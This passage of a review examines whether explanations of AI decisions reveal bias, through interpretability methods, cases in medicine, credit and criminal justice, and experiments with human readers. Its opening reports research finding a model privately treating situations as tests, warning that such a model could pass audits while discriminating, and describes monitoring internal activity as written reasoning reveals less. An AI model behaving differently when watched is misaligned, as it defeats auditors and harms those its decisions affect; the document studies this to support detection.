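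Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to look for problems. Some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although its output did not mention this. This omission matters because a model that behaves differently when tested could pass an audit and still discriminate in use. The researchers confirmed their examples with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those using the comparison methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

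The descriptions also revealed traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation. For a loan application, a description could show that the model had inferred the applicant's gender, but not that gender affected the decision, because a network can represent information that it doesn't use for the task. To test whether gender had an effect, the bank would have to edit the network's activity, as Karvonen and Marks did, or change the application and compare the decisions. The training rewards good reconstruction rather than truth, so a description can be as fluent and wrong as the stated reasons it is supposed to check.

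Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a different technique, the Jacobian lens. It uses derivatives to estimate which concepts a model is ready to put into words at each point, including some that never reach the output. The derivatives are averaged over many positions in a text, some of which add a lot of noise. In preliminary work, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore grouped similar activity, computed a separate average for each group and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor results. This version more reliably identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Both versions are designed to find concepts that the model could put into words, so they might miss a factor that influences a decision in some other form.

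Individual neurons can also provide clues. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had hidden. As with the hospital X-rays, this comparison requires an earlier version without the fault. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

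All of these tests involve known or planted behaviours, or a few cases that researchers could confirm in other ways. None measures what share of unmentioned factors the methods would find in ordinary decisions about loans or jobs. A direct test would check whether someone reading a model's internal activity, without knowing what to look for, could identify the shifts that Arcuschin and colleagues found in open-weight models, such as Gemma's tendency to favour formal writing.

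Anthropic has nevertheless moved its research toward monitoring models' internal activity directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company expects written reasoning to reveal less as models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy internal monitoring. A bank that rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't monitor it this way, because the bank receives only the model's text.

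## Cases from medicine, credit and criminal justice

Unlike planted-bias experiments, the cases below involve models whose faults nobody knew at the start. These cases show how people find faults in practice and what explanations contribute to the search.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They use commercial risk scores to choose the patients, and by industry estimates these scores cover roughly 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, outputs and training objective of one widely used algorithm, along with the health records of patients it had scored at a large hospital.

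At that hospital, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme. Black patients at that threshold had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated an algorithm without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The share of patients above the threshold who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

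The algorithm did not receive patients' race. The fault was label bias. The developer wanted to predict patients' need for care but trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system.

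The researchers found the problem by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score. Comparing their costs would have missed it, because among the top 5% of scores Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading, because the algorithm would have appeared to favour Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the threshold.

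Post-hoc explanations played no part in this. A feature attribution would probably have given high scores to past costs, diagnoses and medications, which all sound like good reasons to offer someone more care. At best, seeing past spending ranked first might have prompted somebody to ask what the algorithm was predicting. But nobody needed an explanation tool to find that out, because the developer had chosen the label and the Society of Actuaries had openly used cost to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one.

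Doctors did not correct the problem either, although they made many of the final enrollment decisions and could see information from each patient's records. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not significant in the reported test. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has little chance of noticing a gap between groups.

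When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the label to an index that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

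### A pneumonia model and the treatment nobody recorded

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

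The rule described a real pattern. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. The model lacked a variable for treatment. Suppose that 15% of patients with asthma would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients. The records would show only the 5% rate. Test patients from the same hospitals received the same care, so a model that predicts 5% would score well on held-out data. If a hospital then used the model to send these patients home, their risk would be at least 15%.

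The project team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma was protective, but the team chose it because they could correct this by changing the weight on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a new kind of readable model to records of 14,199 of the patients. It adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features, plus ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest. The model still gave lower risks to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports the same pattern for heart disease. Caruana believes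 that the neural network of the 1990s had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and that the team didn't know because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them.

The curves also showed that the model barely distinguished between heart rates from 40 to 120. When the researchers checked the records, they found no heart rates in that range. Hospital staff had apparently entered zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured.

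SHAP did not exist in the 1990s, but it would probably have revealed the asthma pattern in a neural network, because asthma was an input that changed the output. Anyone with a little medical knowledge would have found the direction of the effect odd. The doctors had to identify the cause, because neither SHAP nor the readable model had any information about treatment.

Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data and retraining does not solve the problem, presumably because related features such as wheezing can take over part of the effect. With a readable model, an expert can instead redraw the asthma curve without changing the others. Whether they should depends on the model's purpose. An insurer forecasting deaths under current treatment would get better forecasts from the original curve.

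### Shortcuts in X-rays and photographs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned. Like the earlier groups, they took positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. A model could therefore classify the images by any consistent difference between the sources instead of by signs of the disease.

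The models lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues then used heat maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse, and these networks often added or removed the same letters.

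To test the letters' effect, the researchers swapped them between one positive and one negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. They repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one.

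Here the explanations were useful, but only after the drop in accuracy had shown that there was a problem to look for. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes the same order of events. Reading the maps also took expertise. Many people could guess that a printed letter is irrelevant, but the maps also marked the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, and it takes a radiologist to know that doctors do not usually look there for COVID-19.

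Testing a model on data from another hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut. In both datasets that DeGrave and colleagues used, infected patients tended to be in a different position from the others, so a model that relied on position would have kept some of its accuracy when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease.

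Heat maps can miss a signal that is spread over the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests the datasets instead of the finished models. Each "detective" is a network trained to use one particular shortcut. If it can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the shortcut is present. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular open collection. Three collections that medical professionals had curated showed neither shortcut, though they could still contain others that no detective was trained to use.

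Few patients seem to have come to harm. Imaging Technology News reports that at least one faulty model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, possibly only for research, and quotes DeGrave's view that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Shortcut learning has remained a problem since the pandemic. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, notes that it is not exclusive to COVID-19 and that adding more data does not necessarily help. The paper offers software that checks a collection of X-rays before training and flags images for a person to review.

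Heat maps had a clearer success with ordinary photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of classifier on a public collection of 9,963 pictures. Both were very good at recognising horses. The network's heat maps marked the horse and rider, but for some pictures the older classifier's maps marked the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a previously unnoticed tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the older classifier's confidence that a picture showed a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

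Thousands of heat maps are too many to inspect one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar maps for a person to review. For the older classifier's horse pictures it found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on portrait pictures, and tags on landscape pictures. It also revealed that the neural network had learned to treat added borders as a sign of an aeroplane. The network needs square images, so the software fills in the borders of other shapes, and the filling around aeroplanes was usually plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

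They also report a rare case of an explanation exposing an unused variable. A network that played a pinball video game had excellent scores, but its heat maps ignored the flippers throughout. It was scoring by nudging the table. The omission stood out because people know that pinball players use flippers. (Watching the game would have revealed it too.)

### Wrong entries in criminal-risk records

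Unlike the faults described so far, which affected many people, a wrong entry in one person's record affects only that person and doesn't change the model. COMPAS scores are vulnerable to such errors because they use up to 137 variables, many of them entered by hand. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* mentions documented cases of people who received wrong scores because of errors in criminal-history data and had no way to get them corrected after the decision.

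An article in the AI Incident Database describes how a parole board in New York State turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez checked his assessment and found that one input was wrong. The company behind COMPAS treats the input weights as a trade secret, so he couldn't show how much the error had raised his score, and he went back to the board with the same faulty score.

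Rodríguez could find the error without an explanation because he knew his own history, but he needed to know its effect. The company could have shown him by correcting the entry and rerunning the model, without revealing any of the weights. A feature attribution that included the entry might also have helped, but rerunning the model would have measured the effect directly.

Eric Loomis received a six-year sentence in Wisconsin that rested partly on a COMPAS score. He argued in court that he could not properly challenge the score because its formula was secret, according to another article in the AI Incident Database. The state's supreme court ruled against him.

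ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the best-known investigation of COMPAS, reported that the formula wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The journalists meant to include only people they could follow for two years, up to April 2016. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), they mistakenly applied this rule only to people who had not reoffended. Someone whom COMPAS had assessed after 1 April 2014 could therefore enter the data only by reoffending, which made the reoffending rate too high.

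Checking the assessment dates was enough to expose the mistake. An explanation of a model trained on these data could not have shown it, because the people who should have balanced the sample were missing from them. The mistake does not undermine ProPublica's main comparison, since the rate of wrongly flagged people is calculated only from those who did not reoffend. But it would mislead anyone who used the data to estimate how many people with a given score reoffend.

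Even with the right dates, such records measure arrests more directly than crimes. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out that arrests also depend on surveillance and on what the police detect and record. A score that predicts arrests well may therefore be a less accurate measure of how dangerous someone is.

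### What a US refusal notice reveals

Lenders in the United States must give reasons when they refuse a borrower, an advantage Rodríguez did not have. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sets out the current rules. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and include every factor that was a principal reason, but lenders can choose their own method for selecting them.

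These notices are supposed to discourage discrimination, help people qualify next time and let them correct errors. An applicant whose file contains a stranger's collection account can spot the error if the notice lists "collection account" among the reasons. If it gives a broader reason, such as "poor credit history", the applicant has to find out what the lender saw. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The applicant can then check every entry, including those the notice leaves out.

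That second step matters because a notice can omit the entry that most needs checking. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in log-odds, where higher numbers mean a greater risk of default. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley score | Effect of correcting this factor alone |
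|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | −3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | −4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | −4 |

A lender that gives the two reasons with the highest Shapley scores would name late payments and enquiries. If the figure for credit use were wrong, correcting it would help the applicant more than correcting either factor in the notice, but nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it. Ranking factors by the last column would fix this example but fail in others. For example, if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would be listed.

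A missing fact is a harder problem. When a lender uses a credit-scoring system, the reasons it gives must "relate only to those factors actually scored". This rule keeps lenders from inventing reasons, but it also stops a lender whose form never asked about savings from giving the lack of savings data as a reason. The applicant would have to guess that savings might matter and ask whether the lender had considered them.

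Recent changes in federal policy have left the duty to give reasons in place. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, stated that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the law and the official interpretation did not change. In 2026 it removed the "effects test" from its lending regulation. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of unequal effects on different groups, even if the lender applied the same rules to everyone. Lenders now have less legal reason to compare outcomes by group, the method Obermeyer and colleagues used to find the bias in the health-care algorithm.

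### The European position

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. It entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the law mentions an explanation only in its non-binding preamble.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

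That second option is a counterfactual explanation, which could leave out a false collection account. But the GDPR also lets people obtain a copy of their data and have errors corrected, so they can check entries that no explanation mentions. When a fact is missing, the most useful right is to have a human review the automated decision and to put one's own side of the case. Our applicant could use that review to bring up the £60,000 in savings.

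The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role certain high-risk systems played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. Article 10 of the Act may do more to uncover label bias. Mukundan and colleagues note that it covers the assumptions developers make about what their data measure. A developer that had to justify using spending as a measure of medical need would have to consider whether everyone who needs care receives it.

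Mukundan and colleagues want to require institutions to prepare a "Validity Case" for important decisions. An institution would state exactly what it claims to know about a person, give its evidence, and specify what happens if the evidence fails. For example, an employer whose model predicts how long people stay in a job could not treat a predicted short stay as proof that an applicant lacks diligence.

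### How the faults came to light

| Fault | What exposed it | Could a post-hoc explanation expose it? | Knowledge that people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost used as a measure of need | Comparing health by race | No | How sick the patients really were |
| Asthma treated as protective | Doctors reading a simple rule | Probably, but not the cause | How hospitals treat asthma |
| Letters on X-rays | Lower accuracy at other hospitals | Yes, it identified the letters | Where COVID-19 appears on an X-ray |
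| Tag on horse pictures | Individual heat maps | Yes | That a tag is not part of a horse |
| Borders of aeroplane pictures | Groups of heat maps | Yes, but only after grouping | How the software prepares images |
| Wrong entry in Rodríguez's record | Rodríguez himself | Only if it listed the entry | His own history |
| Missing people in ProPublica's data | Checking dates | No | How the sample should have been chosen |

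Explanations worked best when the model used an input that was plainly irrelevant to the task. Even then, the researchers confirmed each finding by changing the input and running the model again. In the two cases where an explanation could not have helped, the evidence came from outside the model. In one it was the results of medical tests that the algorithm was not designed to predict, and in the other it was the dates that determined which people were included in the data.

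This table cannot be used to calculate a success rate for post-hoc explanations, because it contains only faults that somebody found, and people find faults in systems they are able to examine. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, describe their access to a commercial algorithm's inputs, objective and outcomes as unusual. Researchers are also more likely to publish a heat map that reveals a strange shortcut than maps in which they noticed nothing, even if some of the models behind those maps were faulty too.

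In two of the cases, people searched twice, which gives some idea of how much one search can miss. In the pneumonia data, the first search found asthma, and the second also found chest pain and heart disease. In the photographs, researchers first inspected heat maps from every class by hand and found the horse tag, but they missed the aeroplane borders that the second search found. Experts carried out both first searches carefully, and nobody has reported a third search in either case.

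## Whether people notice bias when shown explanations

The researchers who found those faults were examining the models closely. A doctor or loan officer who reads an explanation is usually trying to decide about one patient or applicant, and may not be looking for faults in the model. Randomised experiments can show whether explanations help these readers notice bias, because the researchers know which models are biased and can compare people who see explanations with people who don't.

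### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI as a baseline, six came with an AI model's ratings, and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps alongside the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

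Some of the models described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* were deliberately biased. One gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heat maps marked signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the percentage-point changes from that baseline, as reported by The Hospitalist.

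| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not make up for the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used a biased model. They raised accuracy by 2.2 points with the biased models, from about 62% to 64%, and by 1.5 points with the ordinary one, so there is little sign that they alerted clinicians to the bias in particular. Accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases that the patients did not have.

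Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought the maps were obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was working incorrectly. The accuracy figures can't show why they didn't. Some clinicians may not have understood what a heat map marks, while others may have seen that it marked the bones and accepted the rating anyway. The experiment was also an online survey with participants who were younger than average, so clinicians on a hospital ward could behave differently.

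Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

### A formula that anyone can read

A heat map takes some skill to interpret, but a short formula should be easier. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (preprint 2018, published 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people.

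Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts and the same prediction for each apartment, but only some participants saw the model's formula. The simplest version used only two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

The most important test was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, far more than they are likely to be worth in a one-bedroom home. In the first experiment, people who saw the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who saw only the prediction. The result was the same in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical US levels. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people who had one, and seeing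 the formula made the estimates even worse.

The two-feature formula helped people predict the model's output, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment's odd layout.

These experiments also bear on missing variables. The two-feature model did not receive the number of bedrooms, but participants could see that number on the screen, and those shown the formula could see that it was left out. The omission should have been easy to notice, because the formula was short and perfectly faithful and the missing variable was familiar. Yet people who saw the formula made less allowance for the omission than people who did not. The formula is the model itself, not a post-hoc explanation, but SHAP scores for a linear model are calculated directly from the same weights, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to help people allow for the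 omission any better.

### Gender, and colleges that indicate it

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people in the US to judge whether borrowers on the lending site Prosper would repay on time. They added an invented gender or university to each borrower's profile, then trained simple models biased against women or against people who had attended women's colleges. Participants saw either the gender or the university, never both. In each round of ten borrowers, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

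People were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the chart included gender, but the chart made no significant difference to their view of the model's fairness when it included the university. In both cases, people who saw the chart approved fewer women, even though those shown gender were more likely to recognise the bias. This widened the gap in approvals between women and men.

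Their written comments suggest how this happened with the universities. People without charts used their own ideas about which colleges were good, while those with charts tended to adopt the model's view. One person who saw the charts wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

The charts also made people's predictions more accurate by the researchers' measure, but agreeing with the bias improved that score because Goyal and colleagues had built the gender gap into the repayment outcomes to imitate biased historical records.

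After the first round, the researchers told everyone that the model failed the 80% rule, a US guideline that one group's approval rate should be at least 80% of another's. In the university version, they also told some people which colleges were associated with women. The table shows what changed for people who saw the university.

| Change | More likely to see the model as unfair? | More equal decisions? |
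|---|---|---|
| Adding the chart | No | No, less equal |
| Learning of the bias, without the chart | No | No clear change |
| Learning of the bias and the link to gender, without the chart | Yes | No clear change |
| Learning of the bias, with the chart | Yes | Yes |
| Learning of the bias and the link to gender, with the chart | Yes | Yes |
| Having all three instead of none | Yes | No clear change |

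As the last row shows, telling people about the bias seems to have undone some of the harm the chart caused, but their decisions were no more equal than those of people who received neither the chart nor the information. In every condition, people treated women and men more equally than the model did.

The effect of learning about the bias is less certain than the effect of the chart. Everyone learned about the bias between the rounds, just after answering a question about whether the model was fair to different genders. No group did a second round without this information, so some of the change could have come from practice or from the question itself.

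People who trust a biased model less do not necessarily make fairer decisions. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations that highlighted protected features lowered people's ratings of the model's fairness. People who thought the model less fair overrode it more often, even when this made the outcome less fair.

### Explanations with the evidence left out

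Readers are even less likely to notice bias when an explanation leaves out the feature that would worry them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with experts in law and criminal justice. They built a bail decision model from readable rules, some of which used race and gender, and then produced a second set of rules to "explain" the first. Their program searched for rules that closely matched the model's predictions, but rejected any that mentioned race or gender and favoured those about prior time in jail or failure to appear in court. Such rules can match the predictions well when the permitted features are correlated with race and gender.

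The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation than when they saw the model's real rules. They objected to race and gender when they were shown those features. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the explanation to mislead, so the result shows what a dishonest lender could do, not how often ordinary explanations have this effect.

An explanation can mislead without containing anything false. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes a model the researchers built to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, which sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% accuracy of predicting that everyone would pass.

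The study divided 83 people into three groups and showed each person eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a little information about who had made the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

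People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. In the first group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either other group. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing.

People who saw more detail were also less likely to write that important information was missing. The comparison is not quite fair, because people in the first group could reasonably ask for accuracy figures that the other groups already had, so the result may not show that detail hides gaps. The study was small, and the differences in ratings of overall bias and of gender bias were not statistically significant, so it offers stronger evidence about agreement with the model than about noticing bias.

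### Reasons written by language models

Language models produce explanations in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a chart and could be more persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which high-school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The last column, calculated from the other two, measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

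| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

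Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their data, all four kinds of explanation increased the difference between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the full reasoning increased it as much as the two-sided arguments did. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers without raising acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers. However, each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven or eight points could easily be due to chance.

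People were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. A different model wrote the one-sided argument after the AI had answered, yet people rated it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 generated before answering.

Other experiments have found that explanations increase over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, in which language models' explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. All these experiments tested whether people could spot wrong answers. Bias in a hiring or loan recommendation is likely to be harder to spot, because there is no known correct answer to check a single recommendation against.

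### Telling the causes of failure apart

A reader can miss a bias because the explanation contains no sign of it, because the reader doesn't know enough to recognise the sign, or because the explanation makes the model seem more trustworthy. Each problem needs a different remedy. Researchers can't tell which problem occurred just by comparing people who saw explanations with people who didn't.

One way to check whether explanations contain a sign of bias is to test a program instead of people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains a program on the explanations and tests whether it can answer the question that people would face. If the program fails, the explanations probably don't contain the answer in a usable form. The information is there but people aren't using it if the program succeeds where they fail. For example, Cardozo and colleagues' classifiers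 identified biased models from heat maps in which the researchers could see nothing wrong.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether missing knowledge keeps people from noticing bias. They told only some participants which colleges were linked to women and kept everything else the same. Among people without charts, only those who learned of the link became more likely to see the model as unfair, so not knowing about the proxy was part of the problem.

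Readers may also misunderstand the explanation itself, even if they have technical training. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a study of data scientists who used tools including SHAP. Many misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

A study needs both good and bad advice to detect a rise in trust. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice was correct, so a doctor who agreed with everything would have got a perfect score. Jabbour and colleagues included both kinds. If the heat maps had merely made clinicians more trusting, accuracy with the biased models should have fallen further, but it was slightly higher. Clinicians' failure to understand or act on the maps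 therefore explains their result better than increased trust does. In the bar-exam experiment, by contrast, agreement rose even though the added details contained no information about how the model made its predictions, which suggests that the details increased trust.

A sham explanation can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one at all. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which doctors received the AI's usual advice on insulin doses with an explanation that had been shuffled without their knowledge, so that contributions were assigned to the wrong features. Any effect that a shuffled explanation shares with a real one can't come from what the real one reveals about the model.

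*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used uninformative explanations as a control in experiments that included a biased classifier of wolves and huskies. People who saw these explanations were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people who saw no explanation.

### Aids that researchers have tested

The clearest success came from warning people about the particular case. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told some people that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account. These people corrected the model's overestimate more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The researchers could write the warning because they had designed the apartment so that the model would get it wrong. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases but did not test one. Such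 a model would also need the relevant fact as input.

Making a judgement before seeing the model may also help. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and those who then saw its formula were as good at correcting the model's mistakes as those who did not. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to estimate first. They compared the result with their earlier experiments, which also differed in other ways.

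Telling people about a possible bias in advance has had mixed results. In the study of 200 people described earlier, a general warning led people to reject the biased model only when they also saw concept-based explanations. People in the lending experiment received much more specific information, which helped mainly by offsetting the effect of the chart.

Changing the kind of explanation looks more promising. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared feature-based explanations with examples of similar cases on two prediction tasks. With examples, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, and they kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong. Feature-based explanations lowered accuracy in those cases. This part of the analysis was exploratory and needs to be repeated. Goyal and colleagues cite work by Dodge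 and colleagues, who found that showing the outcomes of similar cases helped people notice unfair differences in treatment, while general descriptions of how a model used its features made the model seem fairer. To help people notice bias, the examples have to include the model's own decisions. The bar-exam study showed similar candidates' real results instead, which hid that the model failed every Black man.

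Explanations can sometimes help by giving people reasoning they can dispute. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's answer moved their judgement towards the right one. Palod and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues found people relied less on a language model's incorrect answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Palod and colleagues also cite Bo and colleagues, whose aids made people less likely to accept bad advice but no better at deciding when to rely on the model.

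None of these experiments asked people to list the facts they thought a good decision should use and then compare that list with the explanation. Making that comparison might help a loan officer notice that savings were missing. The experiment in which people priced each apartment first comes closest, since anyone pricing a home is likely to think about bedrooms. But participants did not have to write down which facts mattered or check whether the model had them.

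## Tests of whether an explanation is faithful

Readers can't tell from an explanation alone whether it describes the model correctly, so researchers have also devised tests of faithfulness that don't involve readers. Most change some input features, rerun the model, and compare the new output with the output expected from the explanation.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

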